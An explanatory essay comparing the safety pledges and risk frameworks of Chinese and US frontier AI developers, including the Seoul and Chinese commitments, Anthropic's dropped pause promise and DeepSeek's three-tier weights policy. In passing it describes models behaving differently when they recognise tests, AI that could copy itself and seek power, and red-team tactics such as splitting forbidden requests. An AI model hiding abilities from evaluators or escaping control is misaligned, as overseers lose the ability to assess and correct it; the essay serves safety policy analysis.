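# Are Chinese and US AI Developers Adopting the Same Safeguards? How to Judge the Evidence

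## The developers, the safeguards and what would count as convergence

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability that any developer has reached. Companies in the United States and China build most of them. These models write software, answer expert questions in science and carry out long tasks on a computer. The same abilities could help someone mount a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, so developers in both countries use safeguards. A safeguard is any step a developer takes to lower the chance that a model causes serious harm, such as testing the model before release or limiting who may use it.

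In 2024, Chinese and US companies signed public pledges about safeguards. In December 2026, the Chinese developer DeepSeek published a risk policy that sorts its models into three grades (Liu, 2026, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*). Because of documents like these, people now talk of convergence, meaning a growing similarity between the safeguards of developers in the two countries, whatever its cause.

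### The developers

Three of the main Chinese developers are large technology companies: Alibaba (the Qwen models), Tencent and ByteDance (the company behind TikTok). The rest are younger firms built around AI: DeepSeek, Moonshot (the Kimi models), Z.AI (the GLM models; formerly called Zhipu) and MiniMax. The main US developers are OpenAI (GPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini), Meta (Llama) and xAI (Grok), which now also goes by SpaceXAI.

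The US developers are much larger than the Chinese ones. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power, and China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* puts DeepSeek's headcount at the end of 2025 at one twentieth of Anthropic's. A small firm has fewer people to run safety tests and write them up, so a thin safety report may reflect a small staff, a lack of concern, or both.

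They also differ in how they release models. Most of the Chinese companies publish the weights of their best models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and publishing them (open weights) lets anyone download, run and modify the model. In the research organisation Epoch AI's table of model releases, entries up to December 2025 list open weights for DeepSeek-R1, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and Z.AI's GLM-4.6. The table lists GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 as accessible only through an API, an interface through which customers send requests to the developer's own servers.

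The national split has exceptions. Alibaba offered Qwen3-Max only through an API, while OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025 and Meta published those of Llama 4.

Whether a developer releases a model's weights affects safeguards more than almost anything else about a release. A company that runs a model on its own servers can screen requests, ban users and fix faults later. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in the second *International AI Safety Report*, an assessment by over 100 experts, that nobody can recall weights once they are released, and that users can remove protections by further training.

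### How far the Chinese models trail

Epoch AI combines scores from dozens of benchmarks (standard tests of ability) into a single index. Every top-scoring model on that index since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. Other estimates from 2026 are similar. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and found it about eight months behind. 80,000 Hours estimates a lag of six and a half months for late 2026, while Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in November that it could reach nine.

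Some reports give much smaller figures for the gap. Caixin Global (2026) reported from Stanford University's AI Index that the top US and Chinese models were 2.7% apart, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave a gap of around 3%, the lowest on record. These are differences in score, and a small difference in score can represent months of progress. Among the late-2025 entries in Epoch's table, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had 154.0 points and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max had 145.3, a difference of less than 6% of the higher score. But Epoch AI calculates that the top of the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace a rise of 8.7 points takes about seven and a half months. The percentage also depends on where the scale starts, so months are the safer unit.

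Measuring the gap in months is also difficult because developers release models in jumps, so a trailing model rarely has an exact match among earlier ones. The pseudonymous commentator scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, describes three ways to handle this: match the trailing model to the next leading model above it, match it to the next one below, or fit smooth lines through both series and compare those. Each method gives a different number. Epoch AI also publishes a gap between open and closed models, which has averaged four months and 8 index points since January 2026. That gap compares release methods regardless of country, so it should not be used as the gap between China and the United States.

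Seven months may also be too low an estimate of the lag. Epoch dates each model by its public release, but ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out that Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models inside the company for months, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly. The article adds two months for this, which is the author's personal estimate. It puts the lag at 13 to 14 months if Chinese developers could no longer learn from US advances, for example by training on the outputs of US models.

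The lag complicates any comparison of safeguards. Several US developers added protections in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that a new model would help novices develop biological weapons. A Chinese model half a year behind may not have reached that point, so its developer's silence at the time proves little. It is fairer to compare what each developer did when its model reached the same level of ability, even though the US model got there some months earlier. The allowance for the lag should be smaller in software work. ChinaTalk finds Chinese models closest to the frontier in agentic coding, where a model writes and runs programs with little supervision, a skill that carries over directly to cyberattacks.

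### The safeguards

In red-teaming, people or automated systems act as attackers and try to make a model misbehave. They might disguise a forbidden request or split it into harmless-looking pieces. Because red-teamers can change tactics as they go, they find faults that a fixed test misses. The result depends heavily on who the red-teamers are, how many rounds they get and what access they have. Bengio and colleagues caution that a red team that finds nothing has not shown that the risk is low.

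A dangerous-capability evaluation tests specifically whether a model could help with a cyberattack or a chemical or biological weapon, or could escape human control. Evaluators give the model tasks or expert questions in the relevant field and score its answers. A higher score means the model is more capable of harm. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and behave differently, so an evaluation can miss an ability that appears later in ordinary use.

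Developers can commit to acting on such results by publishing a frontier safety framework, a set of rules for testing dangerous capabilities and responding when a model reaches a threshold. The rules usually take an if-then form. For example, if a model can meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon, the developer tightens security around the weights, restricts the service and monitors its use. A threshold can be absolute, meaning a fixed level of capability or harm, or relative to what other available models can already do. Under a relative threshold, a company may release a risky model because an equally risky one is already available, but Bengio and colleagues note that a series of small increases in risk can add up to a large one. Their February 2026 table of frameworks has 12 entries, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, but no Chinese developer. The table includes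 only companies that signed the international pledge at Seoul in May 2024, and it predates DeepSeek's policy.

A system card, which some developers call a model card, is a developer's report on a model's safety tests and their results, usually published on the day of release. It describes what happened with one particular model, unlike the framework, which sets the rules in advance.

Data filtering takes place before training. The developer removes material on a dangerous subject, such as papers on how to make viruses more infectious, so that the model never learns it. Filtering is hard to do well because the datasets are enormous and the same paper may help a vaccine laboratory or someone who wants to cause harm. It is especially useful for open-weight models, since a user who removes a model's refusals still cannot recover knowledge the model never learned. Bengio and colleagues cite research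 in which filtering prevented harmful retraining ten times more effectively than defences added after training.

Restricted release limits who can use a model or how they can use it. A developer may offer the model first to a small group, verify customers' identities, provide access only through an API, or withhold the model altogether.

### Four levels of comparison

Two developers can be similar in what they promise, what procedures they set, what results they publish, and how their models behave in tests. Similarity at one of these levels is weak evidence of similarity at the next.

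Two companies can make the same pledge but have very different safeguards, so reading the pledges alone is not enough to compare them. Suppose two invented companies, Alder and Birch, both pledge to test before every release whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. Alder hires virologists, who spend three weeks trying to get a usable recipe out of the model, and its rules forbid release if they succeed. Birch runs 200 multiple-choice questions overnight and lets the product manager decide whether to release the model. Alder publishes 20 pages on its test, while Birch publishes one line saying that its model passed. When an outside laboratory gives both models the same 100 dangerous requests, Alder's model answers four and Birch's answers 61.

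Conversely, a company that has promised nothing might filter its training data carefully and never mention it.

The four levels also differ in how easy the evidence is to get. Companies publish their promises and procedures on their websites. Mint, an Indian newspaper, reported in September 2026 that DeepSeek describes safety assessments and red-teaming throughout development, and recommends human approval before an AI agent takes any significant action. That description could fit either Alder or Birch. Published results are more informative, though the developer chooses what to publish. Tests by outsiders come closest to what a reader cares about, but they are expensive and comparatively rare. As Bengio and colleagues report, outside checks on whether companies follow their own frameworks remain limited, and one study of earlier voluntary commitments found that companies had kept them unevenly.

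Even tests of behaviour can mislead when they compare a closed model with a downloaded one. A closed model reached through an API may have filters that block dangerous requests, while a downloaded model has only the safeguards it learned in training. If the downloaded model does worse, the cause may be the form of release, even if both models were trained in much the same way.

### One Chinese word for safety and security

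The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) can mean either "safety" or "security", as in *shipin anquan* (food safety) and *guojia anquan* (national security). English-language writers on AI mostly use "safety" for preventing harm from a model's faults or misuse, and "security" for protection against deliberate attack. Translators have to choose one or use both. The pledge that 17 Chinese companies signed in December 2024 was published in both languages, and the English version translates *anquan* as "safety and security".

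The China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and political language, argued in 2025 that this has led Western readers to imagine more agreement than exists. Its main evidence is a set of standards that China's internet regulator released in March 2025. The standards require developers to red-team their models with a bank of at least 2,000 questions and update it at least once a month. The questions cover 31 risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity. Ten of the 17 companies behind the pledge contributed to the standards. So when one of those companies reports that it has red-teamed a model for *anquan*, it may have checked for political content, help with weapons, or both.

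The China Media Project also asked three Chinese models in English to recommend exchange programmes on preserving Uyghur culture. Models from Zhipu and DeepSeek gave a stock reply about the government's work for ethnic groups and named no programme. Alibaba's model recommended some and praised government policy. Three answers to one question are a small sample, but they are broadly consistent with the standards.

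This evidence concerns control of information, though, and doesn't show how seriously Chinese developers take the risks of weapons or loss of control. Official Chinese usage of *anquan* does cover those risks. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* describes a government-backed framework from September 2024 that could not rule out a future AI acquiring outside resources, copying itself and seeking power. Brian Tse, who heads the research group Concordia AI, told CNA that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but frame and rank them differently. Because *anquan* is such a broad word, both accounts can be true. When reading a translated document, it is safer to check which hazard it names, such as a pathogen, a cyberattack or a banned opinion, than to rely on the word "safety".

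### Convergence, imitation and the direction of movement

Imitation is convergence that happens because one side copied the other, so it needs more proof than convergence alone. Two developers may also write similar rules because they face the same hazards, read the same research or answer to similar laws. A resemblance between two documents cannot show whether copying or one of these other causes produced it. The resemblance still counts as convergence, and the cause may not matter much to someone who only wants to know whether a Chinese model will refuse to help with a pathogen.

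The gap between Chinese and US developers could close because Chinese developers begin to run tests that US developers already run, which would better protect the public, or because US developers drop those tests, which would leave the public worse off. A measure of similarity alone would score both outcomes the same, so each developer's practice needs to be compared with its own earlier practice as well as with its rivals'.

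US practice has been changing too. Liu reported that OpenAI had paused some internal training to meet its safety standards, and that Anthropic had delayed the start of its next model's training from November 2026 to January 2027 to allow more time for safeguards. These are single decisions that either company could reverse. If they became routine, Chinese developers could improve steadily without narrowing the gap.

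Chinese and US developers might also converge on an approach that came from neither country. US developers have relied heavily on voluntary commitments, whereas CNA describes China as relying on legal duties for developers, state-backed standards and outside testing. The European Union has taken another approach with its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that helps companies comply with EU law. For the most advanced models, the code covers evaluations, security and the reporting of serious incidents. More than two dozen companies had signed it by December 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google but none of the seven Chinese developers. If Alibaba or DeepSeek signed it to sell in Europe, Chinese and US safeguards would become more alike on terms set by the EU.

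## Comparing the public pledges

Developers in the United States and China have made their joint safety promises mainly in two voluntary pledges. The British and South Korean governments announced the Seoul Commitments at an AI summit on 21 May 2024. China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA) and CAICT, a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, launched the Chinese AI Safety Commitments on 24 December 2024. Neither pledge includes a penalty for companies that break it.

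### Who signed

The UK and South Korean governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) had 16 original signatories. Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere of Canada, Mistral AI of France, Naver and Samsung Electronics of South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, and one Chinese company, Zhipu (now Z.AI).

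Scott Singer reported in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (2025) that Zhipu was not the only Chinese company the organisers had approached. The UK government added more organisations to the list on 7 February 2025, and soon afterwards Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* counted three Chinese signatories. DeepSeek and Alibaba had still not signed, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which graded nine developers on evidence up to 3 June 2026.

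The China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) had 17 original signatories, all Chinese. They included six of the seven main Chinese developers, all but Moonshot: Alibaba, Tencent, DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax (under its registered name, Shanghai Xiyu) and ByteDance (through its subsidiary Volcano Engine). The other 11 were Baidu, Huawei, Ant Group, SenseTime, iFlytek, Megvii, 01.AI, Fourth Paradigm, the security firm 360, China Mobile and China Telecom's AI company. Zhipu is the only company on both original lists.

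### Reading the clauses side by side

Two pledges can use the same word for different duties. A reader can compare two clauses by recording, for each, what the company must do, which risk the clause covers, and what an outsider could later identify as a breach.

Signatories of the Seoul pledge promise internal and external red-teaming of their models for "severe and novel threats". Signatories of the Chinese pledge make a firmer commitment on timing, promising that red-teaming experts will test models before every release or update. But for large models, the Chinese clause prioritizes testing understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and performance in fields such as healthcare, finance and law. A company could therefore fully meet the clause by checking that its model gives sound medical advice, without ever testing whether it helps users develop a pathogen.

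The table applies the same method to the main duties. Roman numerals refer to the numbered paragraphs of each text.

| Duty | Seoul Commitments | Chinese AI Safety Commitments | In both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Internal and external, for severe and novel threats | Before each release or update; no mention of severe threats (II) | Yes, but for different risks |
| Thresholds for intolerable risk | Each company sets and explains its own, and checks for breaches (II) | "Realistic safety risk baselines", with no definition (I) | Seoul only, with a weak Chinese counterpart |
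| Promise not to develop or deploy | Applies if the company cannot keep risk below its thresholds (IV) | None | Seoul only |
| Security of weights | Protect unreleased weights from outside attack and insiders | Protect data and infrastructure; no mention of weights (III, IV) | Partly |
| Transparency | Publish a safety framework by February 2025; report what models can and cannot do | Disclose safety measures, capabilities, limits and risks; no deadline (V) | Yes, but only Seoul names a document and a date |
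| Outside scrutiny | External red-teaming; explain what part outsiders play, "if at all" (VIII) | Accept "the oversight of all stakeholders"; no outside testing | Mostly Seoul |
| Safety staff | Assign roles and enough resources (VI) | Appoint a leader and specialised teams (I) | Yes |
| Open-source releases | No specific duty | Adopt "appropriate safety measures" (I) | Chinese text only |
| Poisoned training data | No specific duty | Detect and deal with it promptly (III) | Chinese text only |

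The pledges differ most on what a company must do when a model is too dangerous. Under paragraph II of the Seoul text, a company sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduces it. The company must explain how it chose these thresholds and give examples of situations that would cross them. Under paragraph IV, it may continue only if it judges that the remaining risk will stay below the thresholds. If nothing can reduce the risk that far, it promises not to develop or deploy the model at all.

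The Chinese text contains no such promise. Its closest language is a reference to "risk baselines". A company might treat a baseline as a threshold, but the pledge doesn't define the term, connect baselines to severe harm, or attach any consequence to crossing one.

Even so, the Seoul promise is weaker than it first appears. Each company sets its own thresholds and judges its own models against them, so a company with very high thresholds may never have to stop. Companies can also change their approach if they explain the change publicly.

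Most of the closest matches in wording come from a list of "current best practices" that precedes the numbered paragraphs of the Seoul pledge. That list and the Chinese text use similar words to commit companies to reporting their models' capabilities, limitations and suitable uses, and to applying AI to the world's greatest challenges. Both pledges also commit companies to managing risk throughout a model's development and use. But the Seoul paragraphs on thresholds and stopping, the ones that could hold back a product, have almost no Chinese counterpart.

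Neither pledge mentions biological weapons, chemical weapons or cyberattacks by name. The Seoul pledge leaves examples to each company's own framework, so its substance depends on that framework.

The Seoul pledge also covers only frontier models, which it defines as those that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Read strictly, that would exclude a Chinese model seven months behind the leaders. The Chinese pledge has no such limit. A lagging signatory could use the Seoul definition to excuse not testing its models, but could less easily use it to excuse missing the deadline for publishing a framework.

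Some of the differences suit the companies. Most of the leading Chinese developers publish their weights, so a duty to take care with open-source releases matters more to them than a duty to protect weights from theft. But the Chinese clause is vague, because "appropriate" measures could mean filtering dangerous material out of the training data or adding a warning to the download page.

### What the signatories have done since

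The Seoul pledge is easier to check because companies had to publish a framework by the Paris AI summit of 10–11 February 2025. The Future of Life Institute has recorded their progress twice.

| Company | November 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Published, substantially implemented | Published, substantially implemented |
| OpenAI | Published, implementation in progress | Published, implementation in progress |
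| Google DeepMind | Published, extent of implementation unclear | Published, implementation in progress |
| Meta | Published, extent of implementation unclear | Published, substantially implemented |
| xAI | Published, substantially implemented | Published, implementation in progress |
| Z.AI (Zhipu) | Published, implementation in progress | Not published |
| Mistral AI | Not in the table | Not published |
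| DeepSeek, Alibaba | Not signed | Not signed |

The entries for Z.AI conflict. In the earlier table, the Future of Life Institute (2025) listed the company's framework as published, but eight months later the institute found no framework. The later entry is probably right. The *International AI Safety Report*'s February 2026 table of Seoul signatories' frameworks had no Chinese entry, and the online magazine AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reported after a July 2025 conference that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled the Seoul pledge. The same article called compliance elsewhere patchy, and the French company Mistral is listed with the same failure as Z.AI.

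The ratings for implementation are less reliable than those for publication. Anthropic's implementation ratings in both years, and xAI's in 2025, relied on the companies' own survey answers. The table shows that all five US developers in it published the document they had promised and that Z.AI apparently did not.

US developers have since retreated from the hardest part of the pledge, the promise to stop. According to the Future of Life Institute, by June 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models approached a red line. Some had made pausing depend on what competitors do. Paragraph IV of the Seoul text contains no exception for competitors, so a company that will continue if a rival does is promising less than it did in 2024. These changes bring US companies closer to the Chinese text, which never included a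 promise to stop, but they leave the public with less protection than before.

The Chinese pledge had no deadline, and its record is harder to assess. CAICT asked signatories to send details of their safety teams and test datasets by 15 March 2025, and pointed them to OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks as references. In July 2025 it released a revised pledge with the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of Chinese research institutions. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on that month's World AI Conference, five companies (Honor, Sangfor, Vivo, Qi An-Xin and ZTE) had joined the original 17, and a new website summarised 43 practices for carrying out the commitments. Concordia AI found the summaries too generic to reveal much about any one company.

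The revision left the first five commitments unchanged. The sixth gained a promise to assess the misuse of AI in high-risk situations but lost its references to AI agents and robots, and a new seventh commitment covered international cooperation. The revised pledge still had no thresholds and no promise to stop. AI Frontiers reported that DeepSeek was missing from this second round. However, Concordia AI describes new companies joining the original list, which suggests that the first signatories may not have needed to sign again, so DeepSeek's absence supports no strong conclusion.

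Thirteen Chinese companies signed a separate pledge on AI agents in early February 2026, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. On 10 February, CAICT expanded its safety benchmark to cover deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. The benchmark is of limited use for checking whether signatories keep their pledges, because CAICT has historically published its results without company names, and the tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only some of the new risks.

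Individual companies have also taken steps that fit the pledge. In October 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that ByteDance had a new safety department, which matches the commitment to specialised teams. DeepSeek's three-grade risk policy of December 2026 could count as a set of risk baselines. Both steps came nearly two years after the companies signed, and the timing alone does not establish that the pledge led to either.

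### Consensus or content control?

Singer, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank, says the two pledges show a "surprising consensus among leading AI developers in both countries". He points to their shared promises on red-teaming, transparency and safety teams, and to their sometimes identical wording.

He also acknowledges that the Seoul pledge is built around red lines and the Chinese one is not. He suggests that red lines might have looked too restrictive when the Chinese government wanted to show support for AI after its earlier crackdown on technology companies. He expected the gap to narrow, because China often launches a domestic version of an idea before joining an international effort. For example, it announced its own Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before signing the Bletchley Declaration at the first AI summit in November 2023.

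The clauses support a narrower consensus than the one Singer describes. He presents both pledges as promises to red-team for severe threats, but only the Seoul text mentions severe threats. The two groups of companies agreed only on ordinary risk management, such as putting someone in charge, testing before release and telling users what a model cannot do. Singer also hoped that more Chinese companies would sign the Seoul pledge in Paris, but the number rose only from one to three, and neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba signed.

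It is also unclear how far the Chinese pledge reflects the developers' own views. Singer explains that the ministry behind CAICT also guides the AIIA. When a body so close to the government circulates a pledge, companies may sign it because they agree with it, to please the ministry, or for both reasons.

The China Media Project's reply to Singer starts from the double meaning of *anquan* and the content standards that ten of the 17 signatories helped write. It adds that work on them had begun by February 2024, so the companies knew about the standards when they signed in December. Any model must also meet the internet regulator's standards before it can legally launch in China. One set of sample test questions, written partly by a body that helped draft the standards, treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power. On this reading, the companies promised to put political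 security first.

The pledge's six commitments contain nothing about socialist values, national unity or political speech. The phrase "unauthorized outputs by AI models" comes in the clause on data protection, straight after business secrets and user privacy, so it refers to models leaking private information rather than to censorship. The text better supports the idea that the pledge is about computer security, since two of the six commitments deal with encryption, access controls, poisoned data and attacks on infrastructure.

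The China Media Project's stronger point is that the pledge is vague enough for a company to count tests it already has to run as keeping its promise, and do nothing more. Chinese companies must red-team their models against the regulator's list of risks, and the pledge doesn't say which dangers a red team must look for. The required tests cover more than politics, though. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated a Chinese standard for generative AI that covers biased algorithms, leaked personal information and copyright infringement, as well as rules for answering questions about Chinese politics and history.

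CAICT's concerns have moved closer to Singer's reading since the signing. Its 2024 benchmark covered harmful content, resistance to attack and safety in applications, and CAICT added loss of control and dangerous misuse only in 2026. Its head, Yu Xiaohui, warned at the July 2025 conference that advanced AI could help people misuse chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials. This is good evidence that an influential Chinese institution takes severe risks seriously, but much weaker evidence of what 17 companies meant to promise in December 2024.

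### What a pledge can prove

A signature proves only that a company was willing to make a public promise on a particular date, and US and British experience gives reason for caution. At the Bletchley summit, four major developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. By late April 2024, a few weeks before the Seoul signing, three of them had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

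A pledge is more useful as evidence when outsiders can check whether a company has kept it. The Seoul pledge called for a specific document by a set date, so anyone can confirm that OpenAI published a framework and ask Z.AI for its own. It would be hard to catch a company breaking the Chinese pledge, because almost any test or disclosure would satisfy its commitments on testing and transparency. More Chinese signatories would therefore add little evidence, but it would help a great deal if a named company published its risk baselines and the results of testing a model against them.

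The Chinese pledge may still be an early sign of regulation. DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) put an earlier AIIA pledge on industry self-discipline into English in June 2019, five years before Seoul. Singer traces later Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes to the AIIA's work in that period. If the 2024 pledge also leads to rules, its vague promises could become legal duties, and their wording would matter much more than it does now.

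The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, is on neither original list. But in July 2025 it and Concordia AI published a framework of the kind Zhipu had promised in Seoul, with red lines for severe risks.

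## Comparing company rules for dangerous capabilities

Documents like the Shanghai framework began in the United States. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, followed by OpenAI that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. DeepSeek published its own on 3 December 2026. These documents are more specific than the pledges, so they are easier to compare.

### How a framework works

Each company first chooses which dangers to track. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own improvement. It counts a harm as severe if it could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework adds nuclear and radiological weapons, harmful manipulation, and models that might undermine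 human control. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy focuses on chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by the model itself, and automated research.

Even the US lists don't match. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in its 2025 revision, five months before Google DeepMind added manipulation.

The company then sets one or more thresholds for each danger. OpenAI has two, High and Critical. A model is High in biology if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It is Critical if it could help an expert develop a dangerous new agent, or could carry out the whole process without a person. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it can automate either entire attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and use of software flaws that matter in practice. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical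 Capability Levels and similarly defines them by how much extra harm a model would make possible.

Testing comes next, usually in two rounds. OpenAI first runs automated tests that are easy to repeat on many versions of a model. If the scores reach a warning level, it moves to slower work, such as expert red-teaming or trials in which people attempt a task with and without the model. Google DeepMind sets its warning levels below the real threshold so that staff have time to prepare safeguards before a model reaches it.

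When a model reaches a threshold for dangerous capabilities, the company's rules require certain safeguards. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before it releases a model that reaches its "High" threshold, and while it is still developing one that reaches "Critical". These safeguards include filtering dangerous requests, monitoring accounts and tightening security around the model's weights.

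Finally, each company's rules specify who decides whether the measures are good enough. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, the company's leaders accept or reject it, and a board committee oversees them. Google DeepMind leaves the decision to a corporate governance body, and Anthropic leaves it to its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer. All three companies set their own thresholds, run their own tests and approve their own releases.

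Companies often have to apply these rules when the evidence is unclear. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it had no definite proof that the product could help a novice make a biological weapon. As a precaution, it still treated the product as High and switched on the safeguards. Another company with the same rule and results could have waited for proof.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

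Anthropic's 2023 policy had the clearest promise to stop, saying the company would pause training if its models' abilities outpaced its safety measures. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer includes that promise. Anthropic now expects to hold back on its own only if it has a significant lead over its competitors.

The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. Many of the stricter measures are now among the industry recommendations. Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of goals against which it grades its own progress. It publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, and outside experts review some of them.

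Anthropic justifies the change by arguing that if one careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace and the world may end up less safe. That worry is reasonable, but a promise to pause matters most when a rival is close behind, because that is when pausing would hurt the company most. Anthropic's promise no longer covers that case. The Risk Reports give outsiders more to read than before, though they do less to constrain what the company does next.

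A company can still pause without having promised to. Nine months after the rewrite, Anthropic delayed its next model's training by two months. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also suggested a speed limit on AI that improves itself, as Liu reported. Outsiders now have to judge Anthropic by individual decisions like these, since its written policy no longer specifies when it would stop.

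### The Shanghai framework

The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI organised their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework around two kinds of threshold. A red line marks an unacceptable risk. A yellow line is an early warning that a model is getting close to a red line and needs a fuller assessment.

The two lines create three zones. In the green zone, a developer may release a model with routine monitoring. In the yellow zone, it should strengthen its safeguards and control who gets access. In the red zone, it should suspend development, deployment or both. The red-zone rule is closer to the Seoul promise to stop than anything in the Chinese AI Safety Commitments.

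To place a model in a zone, assessors consider the environment people will use it in, the source of the threat and the model's capability. A model that can write working attack code poses little danger when a trained researcher uses it on an isolated computer in a university laboratory. It is much more dangerous if a criminal group can download it and connect it to the internet. The threat can also come from a careless user, or from the model itself if it acts against its instructions. A test of capability alone would produce the same result in all these cases.

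The framework covers cyberattacks, biological threats, large-scale manipulation and loss of control, so it is at least as broad as OpenAI's. The laboratory has also applied it to models from China and elsewhere.

However, the framework doesn't bind any company. A research institute and a consultancy published it as a model for developers to adopt. It is good evidence that Chinese specialists can write rules as demanding as those of US companies, but it can't show that Alibaba or Moonshot would stop at a red line, because neither has committed to using it.

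### DeepSeek's policy

DeepSeek's policy matters more because a leading developer has applied it to itself. The company put it in the "transparency centre" of its website under a title that describes it as a summary, so DeepSeek's staff may work from more detailed rules than outsiders can read. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* calls it an internal policy, and nothing in the press coverage suggests that an outsider could enforce it.

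DeepSeek's policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, a list very close to the European Union's. DeepSeek is concerned that AI makes weapons more accessible to people who want to cause harm, for example by helping them with design and development. In the policy, manipulation means persuading or deceiving people on a large scale, and loss of control means that humans can no longer reliably steer, change or shut down a model. Unlike the three US companies, DeepSeek does not list automated AI research as a separate danger.

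According to the Chinese news site iFeng (2026), DeepSeek tests what a model can do, what it tends to do, and whether the safeguards work. Liu uses deception to explain the difference between the first two, since a model may be able to deceive people without being inclined to do so. DeepSeek attributes only part of the risk to ability. Much like the Shanghai framework, it also considers what resources the model can use and where people will run it.

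That distinction is sound for a model running on DeepSeek's own servers, but less reassuring for a downloaded model, because users can retrain it and change its tendencies.

#### Two channels, two decisions

DeepSeek assesses downloadable weights separately from its website and API. As the Brazilian business magazine Exame (2026) reports, approval for online service does not authorise the company to publish the weights. A new DeepSeek model could therefore be available on DeepSeek's servers but impossible for customers to install on their own.

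Before it publishes any weights, the company must also test the model in all four risk areas with its online filters switched off, which is closer to how someone who downloads it would run it.

An attacker would go further than switching off filters, which leaves in place the refusals the model learned in training. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in 2025, OpenAI's researchers retrained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity, and then measured the result. The published accounts of DeepSeek's policy do not mention such a test.

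#### The three tiers

DeepSeek sorts each model into a tier by comparing it with the strongest open-weight model and the strongest frontier model available only through a controlled service. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) notes that the company does this separately for each risk area, so a model's overall benchmark ranking doesn't by itself determine its tier. A model can be mediocre in general and still be unusually good at breaking into computers.

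| Tier | Ability in the risk area | What DeepSeek must do before publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the applicable safety assessments |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Carry out a red-line analysis, apply strict safeguards, get approval from the ethics committee and consider a staged release |
| L3 | Equal to or above the frontier | All the main L2 steps, and show a sufficient margin of safety below the red line |

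The technology site ITHome (2026) lists the tests without filters as a requirement of L2, but Liu and TechNode report that these tests apply to every model DeepSeek plans to publish, which would include L1.

The margin of safety is the gap between the risk that remains after safeguards and the level DeepSeek considers unacceptable. At L3 the burden of proof reverses, so the weights stay private unless the company can show that the margin is large enough. iFeng reports that if the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous capability.

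DeepSeek's AI ethics committee supervises all this, and weights at L2 and above cannot be published without its approval. It has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs, drawn from management, safety, legal, policy, model development, product and operations. It can invite outside experts when it thinks it needs them.

The red lines are the weakest part of the policy. According to the Bulgarian news site Actualno's *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, DeepSeek bases them mainly on expert judgement and on an international discussion that is still developing. This fairly reflects the state of the field, and US companies also rely heavily on expert judgement. But OpenAI publishes a sentence describing what a High model can do, while the coverage of DeepSeek's policy gives no such description for any of the four areas. DeepSeek also records the margin of safety internally,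 so an outsider could see that it had published an L3 model but could not check whether the margin existed.

DeepSeek has not kept any model closed under the policy, and it says it remains committed to open weights. We will be able to judge the policy better once the company has had to apply it to a model it would like to publish.

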